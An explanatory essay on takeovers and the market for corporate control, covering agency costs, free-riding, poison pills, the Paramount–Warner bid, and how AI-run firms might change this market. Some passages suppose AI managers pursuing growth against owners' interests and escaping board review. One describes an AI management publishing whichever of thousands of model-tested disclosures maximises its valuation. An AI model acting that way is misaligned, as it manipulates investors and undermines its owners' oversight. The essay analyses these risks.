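# The market for corporate control when every bidder is run by AI

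## Shareholders, managers and what it means for a firm to be AI-run

In the market for corporate control, management teams compete for the right to run a company by buying its shares or winning the votes that come with them. The company is the target, the party seeking control is the bidder, and the current management is the incumbent. Economists and lawyers have studied this market since the 1960s, largely because the legal scholar Henry Manne argued that it disciplines managers who neglect their shareholders. Manne had human managers in mind on both sides. If AI systems ran the companies instead, people would still hold the shares and depend on this contest to remove a management that served them badly. How well it would work for them depends on what shareholders own, what managers pursue when nobody stops them, and how much of the managing the AI does.

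### What a share gives its holder

A share of common stock gives its holder a vote and a claim on whatever the company has left after meeting its other obligations. Shareholders typically get one vote per share, according to EBSCO, and vote on a limited set of matters, most importantly who sits on the board of directors. Some companies also issue shares with no vote, according to Saylor Academy's *Common Stock*. Economists call the common shareholders' claim a residual claim because lenders, suppliers and staff come first, then holders of preferred stock, and common shareholders last. The claim may be worth nothing in a bankruptcy, and even in a good year shareholders receive only what the directors decide to pay out, which may be nothing.

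Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive to run the firm. This formally puts the owners in charge, but Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, showed that they can have little power in practice. He distinguished ownership (having an interest in an enterprise) from control (having power over it) and from management (acting for it). For example, when a child inherits a business, the child owns it but a guardian controls it. Means argued that control of a company lies with whoever has the actual power to choose most of the board.

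In a company with many thousands of shareholders, the shareholders rarely choose the directors. At the annual election, each of them can stay away, vote in person, or sign a proxy, a form that passes the vote to a committee picked by the current management. A small shareholder who votes in person will not change the result. Management therefore comes close to naming its own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

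Shareholders stay quiet because a campaign against the incumbents can cost them more than they gain from it. Suppose someone who owns one ten-thousandth of a company spends $50,000 on a campaign that raises its value by $100 million. The campaigner gets only $10,000 of that gain, and the other owners get the rest without paying anything. The incumbents can charge the cost of their defense to the company.

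Means found an extreme case in the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder held 0.34% of the stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7%, and no director or officer held as much as 0.1%. He then sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who controlled them. Managements without an important stake controlled 44% of the companies and 58% of their combined wealth, while people who owned half the stock or more controlled only 11% of the companies. Means had reliable information for about two thirds of his list and admitted that many of the percentages rested on "careful guesses". The result became famous through the book he and the lawyer Adolf Berle published in 1932, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, and "the separation of ownership and control" has been the standard term for this pattern ever since. A later survey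 of the historical research, *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, concedes that the pattern never held for every American company but still treats the separation as the right starting point for studying them.

Owners did sometimes revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, turned against its chairman, who refused to resign. Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers, and won with 59% of all outstanding votes. Means wondered whether anyone with the same stake but less money and standing could have won.

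*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the cost of this arrangement to owners its modern name, agency costs. In an agency relationship, one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves making decisions on the principal's behalf. Shareholders are principals and managers are their agents. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, including pay schemes and budget limits; what the agent spends on bonding, meaning guarantees of good conduct; and the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would suit the principal best.

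The smaller a manager's stake in the firm, the less of the cost of waste the manager bears. A manager who owns the whole firm and spends $1 million of its money on a pointless private jet loses $1 million. If the manager owns only 1% of the shares, he or she loses $10,000 and the other shareholders lose $990,000. Jensen and Meckling did not think agency costs could be reduced to zero, because it also costs money to monitor managers and for managers to guarantee their good conduct. A firm that falls somewhat short of its greatest possible value may still be as well run as is practical, so any discipline on managers, including takeovers, should be judged by whether it prevents more loss than it costs.

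### Serving owners and seeking growth

How a company uses its spare cash matters much more than jets. Suppose a firm invests $100 million in a new division that will earn 3% a year forever, when its owners could earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk. In *Rates of return on corporate investment*, Mueller values such an investment by multiplying the amount invested by its return and dividing by the return that owners require. The owners have therefore given up $100 million for a division worth $100 million × 3/8, or $37.5 million. Yet the firm is larger, its yearly profit has risen by $3 million, and its accounts show no loss.

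An owner-serving management aims to increase the value of what owners receive, so it would return the $100 million to them as a payout, either a dividend or a purchase of the company's own shares. A growth-seeking management aims to increase the firm's size and resources even when owners lose by it, so it would build the division. At a return of 12%, the division would be worth $150 million, and both managements would build it. An outsider therefore learns little about a management's aims while the firm has plenty of good projects. The difference shows when the firm runs out of good projects but still generates cash. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, called this surplus free cash flow.

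Jensen gave several reasons why human managers lean towards growth. It puts more resources under their control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a firm that rewards middle managers with promotions has to keep creating posts for them. Payouts reduce the resources managers control and make it more likely that the firm will have to ask investors for new money and justify its plans to them. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, added another motive. A chief executive who expands the firm in directions that suit his or her particular talents widens the gap between its current profits and what it would earn under a successor. Shareholders would then lose more by replacing the chief executive, who can use this to ask for more latitude.

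The 3% return in the example is plausible. In 1970 the economist William Baumol and three colleagues estimated that large corporations earned between 3.0% and 4.6% on the cash they reinvested, when shareholders could earn 13% to 18% on the stock market as a whole. Other economists disputed the finding almost at once. The method was open to criticism because it inferred returns from later changes in accounting profit, and the researchers had to choose the time lag. Mueller avoided that choice by comparing what 699 large corporations invested between 1970 and 1988 with the change in their market value. His results were consistent with the complaint about poor investment decisions, but his method relies on the stock market valuing companies correctly on average, so it does not settle the dispute. For a single industry, Jensen cited estimates that oil companies in the early 1980s got back from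 less than 60 cents to 90 cents of value for each dollar they spent on looking for and developing oil. Overinvestment on this scale does happen, but it is harder to say how common it is across the economy.

Owners whose managers behave like this have a handful of remedies:

- The board can dismiss the chief executive.
- In a proxy fight, a dissident shareholder puts up rival candidates for the board and asks the other shareholders for their votes.
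- In an activist campaign, a hedge fund buys a minority stake and presses for a change of policy or of management, with a proxy fight as the threat in the background.
- In a tender offer, a bidder offers to buy shares from the shareholders directly, and if the target's board opposes the offer it is a hostile bid.
- In a merger, the boards of two companies agree to combine them, usually subject to a shareholder vote, and often only one of the two managements keeps its job.

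A hostile bid is possible because shareholders, who hold the corporation's residual claims, can generally sell them without anyone's permission. Jensen and Meckling include this feature in their definition of the corporation. Managers may object to the buyer, but they don't own the shares. The buyer's plans for the company don't affect this, so a growth-seeking bidder can make a tender offer just as an owner-serving one can.

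### Degrees of AI management

An AI-run firm is a company or fund in which AI systems decide strategy, spending and bids for other companies, whoever legally owns it. Firms can be AI-run to different degrees, and an older distinction helps to describe these. Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that organisations commonly have one group of people initiate and carry out decisions and another ratify and monitor them. In a company, the managers do the first and the board does the second.

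At the lowest degree, AI advises people, who may rely heavily on its analysis but still initiate, approve and oversee every important decision. An early and much publicised case was Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced as a member of its board in 2014. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) point out in *Self-Driving Corporations?* that Vital was legally only an observer. Möslein writes in *Robots in the Boardroom* that it helped to approve two investments in drug research companies, but was not yet artificially intelligent in the proper sense.

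At the next degree, AI decides under human review. It draws up the budget or picks the acquisition and carries it out, while people approve the plan and monitor the results. At the highest degree, AI makes all the firm's decisions and no person checks them. Humans still own the shares, receive any payouts and keep any votes the shares carry.

Legal scholars imagined this last kind of firm some time ago. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) recounts Meir Dan-Cohen's idea of a "personless corporation", in which computers replace the management but the firm's legal status doesn't change, and Martin Petrin's forecast that board and executives will eventually merge into a single AI unit. A still more radical proposal is the "A-corp" of *How to Count AIs* (2026), in which one or more AI entities would receive the "owner" permissions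 and an accompanying cryptographic key. An AI-run firm as defined here has human owners instead, and the problem is what happens to them.

In a working company, it is hard to tell whether people review the system's decisions or merely hold the title. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, although Armour and Eidenmüller mention one reading of its statute under which a company's charter could do away with the board altogether. A company could satisfy the requirement with a board of people who sign whatever the system puts before them because they lack the time and expertise to judge it. Means had already found with human managers that legal power can differ from factual power, and that only factual power shows who is in control. By that test, a firm whose board could not in practice reject the system's plan is AI-run to the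 highest degree, regardless of what the board's minutes record.

It is unclear whether such a firm would have agency costs. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that these would largely give way to the difficulty of choosing and specifying the algorithm's goal, because an algorithm pursues the goal it receives, whereas human managers have interests of their own. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), considers the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance. Armour and Eidenmüller's view depends on somebody giving the system the right goal and the system actually pursuing it. If either condition fails, the owners suffer a residual loss much as they would under a self-interested human manager.

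AI management would remove some of the human reasons for growth, such as pay that rises with sales or the need to find posts for ambitious deputies, but others might remain. A system with almost any ambitious goal can do more with $100 million held by the firm than with $100 million paid out to shareholders, and a management that is costly to replace remains so whether it is human or AI. A system whose designers rewarded it for expansion could also pursue that aim more consistently than a person would, and Armour and Eidenmüller warn of one-sided goals that algorithms pursue with the utmost effectiveness. None of this shows that AI managers would seek growth, but the fact that they draw no salary is not enough reason to assume they would serve the owners.

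A market for corporate control in which every bidder is an AI-run firm of the highest degree is still hypothetical, though experiments that put AI systems in charge of a business have begun. If algorithms come to manage better than people do, Armour and Eidenmüller expect the pressure for profit to push companies into working without human decision-makers. The same pressure would apply to the firms and funds that make bids, so the owners of a company that reinvests at 3% would depend on a bidder that is itself an AI-run firm. That bidder might pay out the cash, but it might equally want the company in order to have more to reinvest. In that case, the target's shareholders would receive a one-time payment for their shares, and the 3% projects would continue under new management. It is therefore unclear whether the contest for control would still serve human owners or merely replace one growth-seeking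 AI management with another.

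## How a low share price invites a takeover

Before the 1960s, few legal scholars expected a change of control to help shareholders. Carney (1999) recalls in *The Legacy of "The Market for Corporate Control"* that they saw a takeover as the replacement of one unaccountable management with another, possibly greedier one. Economists mostly studied mergers as a threat to competition. In *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne (1965) argued, without mathematics or data, that many takeovers happen because somebody expects to run the company better, and that even shareholders who take no part in the contest gain from this.

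### Manne's argument

A badly run company earns less than it could, so investors pay less for its shares. Each share still carries a vote, and the votes become more attractive to an outsider as the share price falls further below what it could be under good management. An outsider that notices the gap buys enough shares to elect a new board. The new board replaces the managers, profits recover, and the outsider's shares rise in value.

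Manne answered the fear of greedy raiders by arguing that control of a company generally costs too much for anyone to buy it just for the managers' pay, so the return has to come from better management. This argument is weaker against a growth-seeking bidder, because that bidder wants the company's resources rather than a salary and pays for them with its own shareholders' money.

The whole argument depends on Manne's stated premise that managerial efficiency and the share price have a "high positive correlation". He knew the objection that most people who trade shares lack reliable information, and replied in a footnote that "intelligence rather than ignorance ultimately determines the course of individual share prices". Lehn (1999), in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*, finds the theory in the footnote a bit loose, but sees in it the core of what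 economists later called the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that share prices reflect the available information about a company.

Manne expected share purchases to correct bad management more often than proxy fights, because a buyer keeps the gain on every share it buys, while a challenger in a proxy fight has to share the gains with every other shareholder. A merger needs the consent of the target's managers, who can hold out for a payment to themselves. Manne therefore predicted that shareholders would receive a smaller premium over the market price in mergers than in tender offers, and Carney reports that later studies supported this prediction.

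An investor who spots a badly run company can buy it or arrange its sale to someone else. Burkart, Lee and Voss (2025) model this choice for a large shareholder in *The Evolution of the Market for Corporate Control*. In their model, arranged sales increasingly replace direct takeovers as more investors enter the market. In either case, somebody has to believe that the company would be worth more under different management.

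### When a bid pays

Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 in total under the incumbent and would be worth 140 under an owner-serving manager. A bid costs 5 in research, advice and fees. A bidder that buys all the shares for a total price P, and then manages the company for its owners, makes

profit = 140 − P − 5.

The bid is profitable if P is below 135. Shareholders who expect nothing better should accept anything above 100, although each may hold out for a share of the improvement (the free-rider problem). At a price of 125, the shareholders gain 25 and the bidder gains 10.

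In general, a bid can be profitable only if the bidder would increase the company's value by more than the bid costs. An incumbent who kept the company at 136 would be safe, because a bidder would have to spend 5 to gain 4. According to Carney, Manne accepted that nothing changes when removing an agency cost is more expensive than the agency cost itself.

The market price will rarely be exactly 100, because shareholders know that a bid may come. If they see a 25% chance of a bid at 125, and expect the company to stay at 100 otherwise, the shares are worth

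0.25 × 125 + 0.75 × 100 = 106.25.

An observer who judged the incumbent by this price would put the company 33.75 below its potential, when the true shortfall is 40.

When shareholders expect a bid, they also make it more expensive, because bidders commonly offer a premium over the market price. A 25% premium on 106.25 brings the offer to 132.81 and leaves the bidder a profit of about 2. Once shareholders expect 132.81 instead of 125, the price rises to about 108.20, and the same premium brings the offer to about 135.25. The bidder would then make a loss, so shareholders' belief that a takeover was likely protects the incumbent. A 25% premium is modest, since Econlib puts the average gain to target shareholders at 40–50%. Bidders who offer that much without overpaying must expect to add more value than the bidder in this example.

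### Prices and takeovers in the data

According to Lehn, there was plenty of evidence by 1999 for Manne's view of hostile takeovers. The targets generally had a low market value relative to the book value of their assets, and many had squandered free cash flow on bad projects. The link between low valuations and bids was much harder to find in takeovers of all kinds. Several studies found that a low valuation made a bid only slightly more likely or had no effect, and in one of them the targets had higher valuations than other companies.

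A low share price attracts bidders, but the prospect of a bid raises the price. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, call these the trigger effect and the anticipation effect, and suspected that each was obscuring the other. To separate them, they first replaced the raw valuation with a discount, which is the gap between a company's potential and actual value, divided by its potential value. If a company is worth 100 but could be worth 140, the discount is 40/140, or 29%. Potential value can't be observed, so in the simpler of two versions they estimated it from the company at the 80th percentile of valuations in the same industry.

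Edmans and colleagues needed price changes unrelated to a company's management or its chance of being bought, so they looked at mutual funds whose investors had withdrawn at least 5% of the fund's assets. Such a fund has to raise cash whatever its managers think of the companies it owns. The researchers calculated what each fund would sell if it cut all its holdings by the same proportion, and found that the affected shares fell and took about two years to recover fully. Their sample contained 6,555 bids made between 1980 and 2007, and excluded financial companies and utilities.

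An average company had a 6.2% chance of receiving a bid in a given year. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the discount was associated with an increase of one percentage point in that chance. When the researchers used the fund withdrawals to isolate the effect of price, the increase was seven points, enough to double the average company's chance. They also estimated that each additional point of takeover probability reduced the discount by 1.2 points. Investors anticipating a bid in the following year could directly explain about a third of that reduction.

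The seven-point figure is now doubtful. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that the standard way of calculating pressure from fund withdrawals accidentally includes the share's own return in the same quarter. A company whose shares fell because of bad news could therefore look as if funds had been forced to sell its shares. After he removed the error, withdrawals had a negligible effect on prices, and the later recovery disappeared. Berger (2019) used the same method and found apparent effects of mispricing on investment, share issues and payouts, then showed that selection bias produced them. The one-point association doesn't depend on fund withdrawals, but it is only a correlation, and anticipation of bids may have made it smaller than the true effect. A low price probably attracts bidders, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how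 strongly.

The fund study also raises a problem for Manne. If forced selling can trigger a bid, a company can become a target without any change in its management. An owner-serving company worth 140 whose price temporarily falls to 100 looks just as cheap as one that wastes 40. A growth-seeking bidder could profit from buying the first company without improving anything.

### When AI systems set the price

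If AI systems do the work of managers, analysts and traders, Manne's premise might hold better than it did in 1965. An AI analyst could read every filing of every listed company, including small ones that human analysts ignore, and compare each project with similar ones elsewhere. It might notice that a new division earns 3% when owners could earn 8% on other investments, even though the accounts show only rising profits. The share price would then fall sooner, and a bidder would have a better estimate of what the company is worth under its current managers.

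But traders don't always profit from what they know. In *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang model speculators whose trades reveal information to managers, who then make better decisions. Those decisions make selling on bad news less profitable, so bad news enters prices more slowly than good news. A takeover could have the same effect. Suppose a company trades at 120 and a trader knows it is worth only 100 under its current management. The trader sells borrowed shares, planning to buy them back at 100, but the falling price attracts a bid at 125 and the trader loses 5 per share. A trader who foresaw the bid might not sell at all.

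AI traders would also become better at predicting bids. If they can tell that a company would be worth 140 under another manager, they will buy its shares before the bidder does. If they see a 50% chance of a bid at 125, they will push the price from 100 to 112.50. A bidder offering a 25% premium over that price would pay 140.63, which is more than the company would be worth under the new manager. More informative prices could therefore make it easier to find bad managers but less profitable to replace them.

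How much a bidder learns from the price also depends on how much the traders differ from one another. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) point out that managers and other decision makers can learn from prices even if they know more than the traders do, as long as the traders know some things those decision makers don't. When thousands of people trade, each may know something different about a company's customers, products or staff. If most traders ran on a few similar AI models and read the same documents, a bidder using one of those models would learn much less from the price, because it would already have worked out more of what the traders knew.

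The managers would know who reads their reports. Human managers choose their words with investors in mind, but they can't test a draft on them. An AI management could run thousands of drafts past models like the ones analysts use and publish whichever produced the highest valuation, without making any false statements. If this raised the price from 100 to 130, a bidder could make at most 5, and any ordinary premium would turn that into a loss. Traders could protect themselves by giving more weight to the cash that owners actually receive. But a growth-seeking management can always describe the cash it keeps as investment in future profits, and traders may need years to find out whether that is true.

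### Failings that every manager shares

Even a perfectly accurate share price would not be enough by itself to invite a takeover, because a bidder can profit only from failings that it does not share. The figure of 140 is the company's value under a manager that serves its owners. If the bidder has the same failing as the incumbent, the company will be worth 100 under either of them, and a bidder that pays the market price will lose the 5 it spent on the bid.

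Suppose a company is worth 100 under its current AI manager but could be worth 140. Suppose also that 30 of the shortfall comes from a tendency all AI managers share, such as reinvesting cash that the owners could use better elsewhere, and the other 10 from this manager's own mistakes. An AI-run bidder could raise the value to 110 and, after costs of 5, could pay at most 105. A takeover might therefore correct this manager's own mistakes, but the owners would still lose the 30.

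The shared failing would also be hard to detect. Edmans and colleagues estimated a company's potential from its more highly valued peers, and bankers looking for cheap companies make similar comparisons. If the best AI-run companies in the industry reached only 110, this one would appear to trade at a 9% discount instead of 29%. A company that matched its peers would show no discount.

Human managers also share failings, such as a taste for growth, yet takeovers have corrected some of them, partly because bidders can have different incentives from the managers they replace. Edmans and colleagues contrast the chief executives of ordinary companies, whose pay tends to rise as the firm expands, with the managers of leveraged buyouts (takeovers financed largely with debt), who take a share of the profits above a threshold return. Two AI systems built on the same model could also have different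 goals, and a system that its owners had successfully directed to maximise payouts could profit by replacing one that sought growth. Different goals would help less if both systems made the same mistakes, such as overestimating what new projects will earn. Experiments could test whether AI models tend to do this.

A single exception might break the pattern. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, notes that Manne never specified how new managers would improve a company, and likens his view to the Austrian economists' idea of the entrepreneur, who sees opportunities that competitors have missed. If every AI manager wasted 40, a bidder that did not could buy one company after another at 125 and make 10 on each. That profit is a strong incentive to build a different kind of manager, or to keep some capable human ones. But few bidders can buy a large company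 with their own money. If the lenders relied on AI analysts with the same blind spot, those analysts would value the company at 100 under any management and advise against financing an offer of 125.

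## How a hostile bid succeeds or fails

A bidder that has found a badly run company, and lenders who agree with its assessment, still has to acquire the shares. The target's board will oppose the bid, and the law limits how fast the bidder can move. Even shareholders who would gain from the takeover can make it fail by holding out for more.

### The course of a bid

A bidder may begin by buying some of the target's shares on the stock market. In the United States it has to disclose its holding, and whether it wants control, within five business days of passing 5% of a listed company. If its holding would exceed roughly $130 million, it generally has to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before buying more.

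Next the bidder arranges the money, because shareholders have little use for an offer it may be unable to fund. It then makes a tender offer, which sets a price, a deadline and conditions, typically including a requirement that holders of more than half the shares accept. The offer must stay open for at least 20 business days, and shareholders can withdraw their tendered shares during that time. The target's board must give its opinion of the offer within ten business days. It can also look for another buyer or put up a defence.

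If enough shareholders accept, the bidder buys their shares and takes control. It can then merge the target into a company it owns, which turns the remaining shares into a right to cash whether or not their holders agree. This merger is called a squeeze-out, and a bid can depend on it.

### Why shareholders refuse a good offer

Take again the company that is worth 100 under its incumbent and would be worth 140 under the bidder, which spends 5 on the bid. The bidder offers 125 on condition that more than half the shareholders sell, and for the moment assume that it cannot squeeze anyone out. A shareholder with a tiny holding can't change the result. For every 100 of shares at their present value, that shareholder ends up with:

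| | Sells | Keeps the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bid succeeds | 125 | 140 |
| Bid fails | 100 | 100 |

Keeping the shares is better if the bid succeeds and no worse if it fails. Everyone therefore keeps them and the bid fails, although each shareholder would have gained 25 if all had sold. The same reasoning rules out every price below 140. At 140 the shareholders will sell, but the bidder's profit is then

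140 − 140 − 5 = −5,

so nobody makes the bid. This is the free-rider problem: the shareholders who keep their shares enjoy the improvement without paying for it. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, concluded that the common belief in takeovers as a check on bad managers was wrong for companies with many small shareholders. A larger improvement doesn't help either. If the company would be worth 300 under the bidder, the shareholders will want 300.

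The argument assumes that shareholders know whether the bid will succeed. Lucian Bebchuk dropped that assumption in *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares*. Suppose the bidder promises to pay 125 for every share it receives, even if too few shareholders sell to give it control. A share that is kept is worth 140 if the bid succeeds and 100 if it fails, or 125 on average when the chance of success is 62.5%. Enough shareholders may then sell for the bid to succeed some of the time. But the shares are also worth only 125 on average to the bidder, which still loses about 5 if there are very many small shareholders.

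Large investment funds weaken the problem more. A fund with 8% of the shares may believe that its own decision will settle a close contest. It then compares the 125 it would get by selling with the 100 it would have if the bid failed, and sells.

### Two ways to make a bid pay

A bidder can profit from the improvement on shares it already owns. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) showed that this lets a large minority shareholder partly solve the free-rider problem. If the bidder buys 20% of the company at a price that values the whole company at 100, it pays 20 for shares that will be worth 28. It buys the rest at a price that values the company at 140, so it makes nothing on those shares. The gain of 8 on the first 20% covers its cost of 5 and leaves a profit of 3. The smallest stake that covers the cost is 12.5%, because 12.5% of the improvement of 40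 is 5.

The disclosure rule makes such a stake expensive. Suppose the bidder buys 5% at 100 before anyone knows its plans, and then has to pay 120 for the other 15%. It gains 2 on the first purchase and 3 on the second, which together only just cover the cost. Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn (2009) examined more than 10,000 bids in *Merger Negotiations and the Toehold Puzzle* and found that early stakes had become rare since the 1980s but were still normal in hostile bids. Where bidders had them, they averaged about 20%.

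The squeeze-out is more profitable for the bidder. If the bidder can force out the remaining shareholders at 125 once it has a majority, a shareholder who holds out will get 125 instead of 140. Shareholders gain nothing by holding out, so they sell, and the bidder keeps 10 after its costs.

Grossman and Hart considered company charters that exclude shareholders who don't sell from part of the gain. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan later designed a squeeze-out mechanism that also works when there are large shareholders, and found it similar to American takeover law in practice.

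A squeeze-out can also push shareholders into a bad sale. A bidder might offer 105 for the first 51% of the shares and announce that it will squeeze out the rest at 85. If everyone sells, each receives about 95 on average, which is less than the 100 the shares are worth now. Yet a shareholder who expects the others to sell will sell too, to avoid getting only 85. A growth-seeking bidder could use such an offer to buy a well-run company for less than it is worth. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the oil company Unocal to resist a two-part offer, partly because it pressured shareholders in this way, and boards have relied on the decision ever since.

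### What a board can do

The most powerful defence is the poison pill, formally a shareholder rights plan. It gives every shareholder except the bidder the right to buy new shares at half price if the bidder's stake passes a set level, often between 10% and 20%. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 1 each and the bidder owns 20. The pill lets the owners of the other 80 shares buy two new shares at 0.50 each for every share they hold. If they all do so, they pay in 80, and the company is worth 180 and has 260 shares. The bidder's stake falls from 20% of the company to under 8%, and its value falls from 20 to less than 14.

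Bidders almost never trigger the pill. The board can cancel it at any time, so the bidder has to persuade the directors or replace them in a proxy fight. A board can also adopt a pill in a day without asking shareholders, so a company without one is almost as well protected as a company that has one.

A staggered board makes the directors harder to replace. Usually a third of them come up for election each year, so a bidder needs to win two annual elections to get a majority. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, looked at hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 and compared targets that had a staggered board the bidder could not get around with the other targets:

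| Outcome for an average target | Without such a board | With such a board |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| First bidder bought it | 34% | 14% |
| Another buyer bought it | 32% | 25% |

"The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards" found no bidder in its data that won control by winning elections against an effective staggered board. The paper estimates that these boards reduced target shareholders' returns by 8–10% over the nine months after a bid, because higher offers for some companies did not make up for the offers that others lost.

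Lynn Stout, a law professor, replied in the same year that these figures covered only companies that had already received a bid. She argued that protection from takeovers might have raised their value earlier, for instance by making employees and suppliers more willing to commit to the company. *Board Classification and Managerial Entrenchment* (Bates, Becher and Lemmon, 2008), however, found that from 1990 to 2002 companies with staggered boards were slightly less likely to receive a bid, but no less likely to be acquired once they had. This is compatible with the first study's findings, because the 2008 paper also counted friendly bids, which a staggered board does not obstruct. The first study is still more relevant to hostile bids, though it covered a small number of cases and companies choose their own defences.

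The industrial gas company Airgas had both a poison pill and a staggered board when Air Products offered Airgas shareholders $70 a share in cash. Air Products won three board seats in 2010 but needed a second election for a majority. In 2011 a Delaware court let Airgas keep its pill, and Air Products gave up. In 2015 Air Liquide agreed to pay $143 a share for Airgas. Shareholders who kept their shares did well, although they waited nearly five years and nobody in 2011 could have known the later price.

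Most of the largest American companies have since given up staggered boards, so a bidder can usually replace the whole board at one annual meeting. Until then, the poison pill blocks its bid.

### Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery

In September 2025 a share of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO, CNN and the Warner film studio, cost $12.54. Paramount Skydance, a smaller media company led by David Ellison, made six proposals to Warner's board over 12 weeks. The board instead agreed to sell the studio and streaming businesses to Netflix for $27.75 a share, mostly in cash, while Warner's shareholders would keep the cable networks as a separate company. On 8 December Paramount (2025) went directly to the shareholders and offered $30 a share in cash for the whole company.

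The Netflix deal was worth more only if the cable networks were worth more than $2.25 a share. Paramount valued them at no more than $0.50, and Warner's board valued them much more highly. The board also objected that Paramount might never complete the purchase. Fortune (2025) reported that the board called the offer "illusory" because Paramount could change or withdraw it at any time and could not get regulatory approval before it expired. A month later, Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) told shareholders that Paramount, with a market value of $14 billion, was trying to raise $94.65 billion, and that the combined company would owe $87 billion. Leaving the Netflix agreement would also cost Warner about $4.7 billion in fees and interest, or $1.79 a share. Shareholders would have borne that cost only if Paramount's purchase failed, so the figure overstates the case against the offer. If the purchase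 succeeded, they would have received their $30 a share, and Paramount would have owned the company that paid the fees.

Paramount could not have completed its tender offer without the Warner board's cooperation, even if every shareholder had accepted. Warner Bros. Discovery's *Schedule 14D-9* (2026), its formal response to the bid, lists the offer's conditions. One required Warner to sign a merger agreement with Paramount. Another required an exemption from a Delaware law that can delay a squeeze-out for years, which the board could also arrange. None of the conditions mentioned a poison pill, so Warner evidently had none in force.

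Paramount therefore used the offer mainly to put pressure on the directors. Paramount (2026) asked shareholders to tender to "register their preference", and at the same time began a proxy fight against the Netflix deal. By 21 January shareholders had tendered 168.5 million shares, about 7% of the total. According to Fortune (2026), the number had fallen to 42.3 million, or less than 2%, by 9 February. Shareholders may have preferred Netflix's deal, but they also had little reason to tender shares when the offer could not close for months.

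Paramount kept its price at $30 for more than two months and tried to resolve doubts about its financing. Ellison's father Larry, the founder of the software company Oracle, offered a personal guarantee of $40.4 billion, but the board still rejected the bid, as Bloomberg's *Warner Bros. Rejects Latest Paramount Bid, Favoring Netflix* (2026) reported. The antitrust waiting period expired on 19 February. Netflix allowed Warner seven days to talk to Paramount, which then made a revised proposal. Paramount's *Schedule TO/A* confirmed the proposal on 24 February.

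Two days later the board found the new proposal superior. According to Paramount (2026), the price was now $31 a share. Paramount would also pay the $2.8 billion that Warner owed Netflix for breaking their agreement, and $7 billion to Warner if regulators blocked the purchase. The Ellisons' trust committed $45.7 billion, and three lenders promised another $57.5 billion. Netflix declined to raise its bid. Paramount and Warner signed a merger agreement on 27 February, which turned the hostile bid into a friendly one.

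This also removed the free-rider problem. Shareholders vote on a merger together and the majority's decision binds everyone, so nobody can keep a share and wait for it to rise. Warner's shareholders approved the merger in April. In July twelve states sued to stop it, but they later settled, according to *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* from CBS News, which the buyer owns. The purchase closed on 6 October 2026. Qazinform's *Harry Potter, SpongeBob and CNN under one roof as Paramount completes Warner* gives the final payment as $31.01666668 a share. The amount above $31 is six days of a fee that Paramount had agreed to pay for any delay after September.

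The board's resistance won Warner's shareholders an extra dollar a share, about $2.5 billion in total, and a more certain deal. But an incumbent that wanted only to keep its job could have raised the same objections, and outsiders would have found it hard to tell the difference. Warner's managers at least had a financial reason to accept a deal eventually. In its formal response, the company valued the unvested share awards of its chief executive, David Zaslav, at up to $601 million if Paramount bought the company at $30 a share and then dismissed him.

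### What AI would make cheaper

Much of a bidder's cost of 5 is for work that AI can do or speed up: searching for targets, valuing them, reading contracts and drafting documents. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) provides some experimental evidence for the legal part. Law students did six legal tasks, and OpenAI's o1-preview raised their productivity by 34% to 140% on most of them. Later models are much more capable. But these were short exercises, and a mistake in a takeover document can cost far more than the hours saved in writing it.

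Suppose AI cuts the cost of a bid from 5 to 2. An incumbent who keeps the company at 136 is then no longer safe, because a bidder would spend only 2 to gain 4. The stake a bidder needs beforehand falls from 12.5% to 5%, since 5% of the improvement of 40 is 2. American law also requires disclosure at 5%, so a bidder could in principle cover its costs before it had to reveal itself. For large companies, however, the bidder would usually have to give antitrust notice first.

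Cheaper work does not solve the free-rider problem. A bidder with no stake and no way to squeeze out the other shareholders would lose 2 instead of 5, so it still would not bid. AI advisers might even make the problem worse, because a small shareholder who would have sold at 125 out of ignorance would learn that the shares will be worth 140. But they could ease the problem if one adviser decided for most of the small shareholders. The bid would fail if that adviser told them all to hold out, so it could accept 125 for all of them.

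AI wouldn't shorten most of the wait either. Paramount's purchase took 302 days from the tender offer to the closing, and 221 of those days came after both boards had agreed. During that time shareholders voted, regulators in several countries examined the merger, and the states went to court. Better software might help regulators read documents faster, but minimum waiting periods and court dates don't depend on how fast a bidder works.

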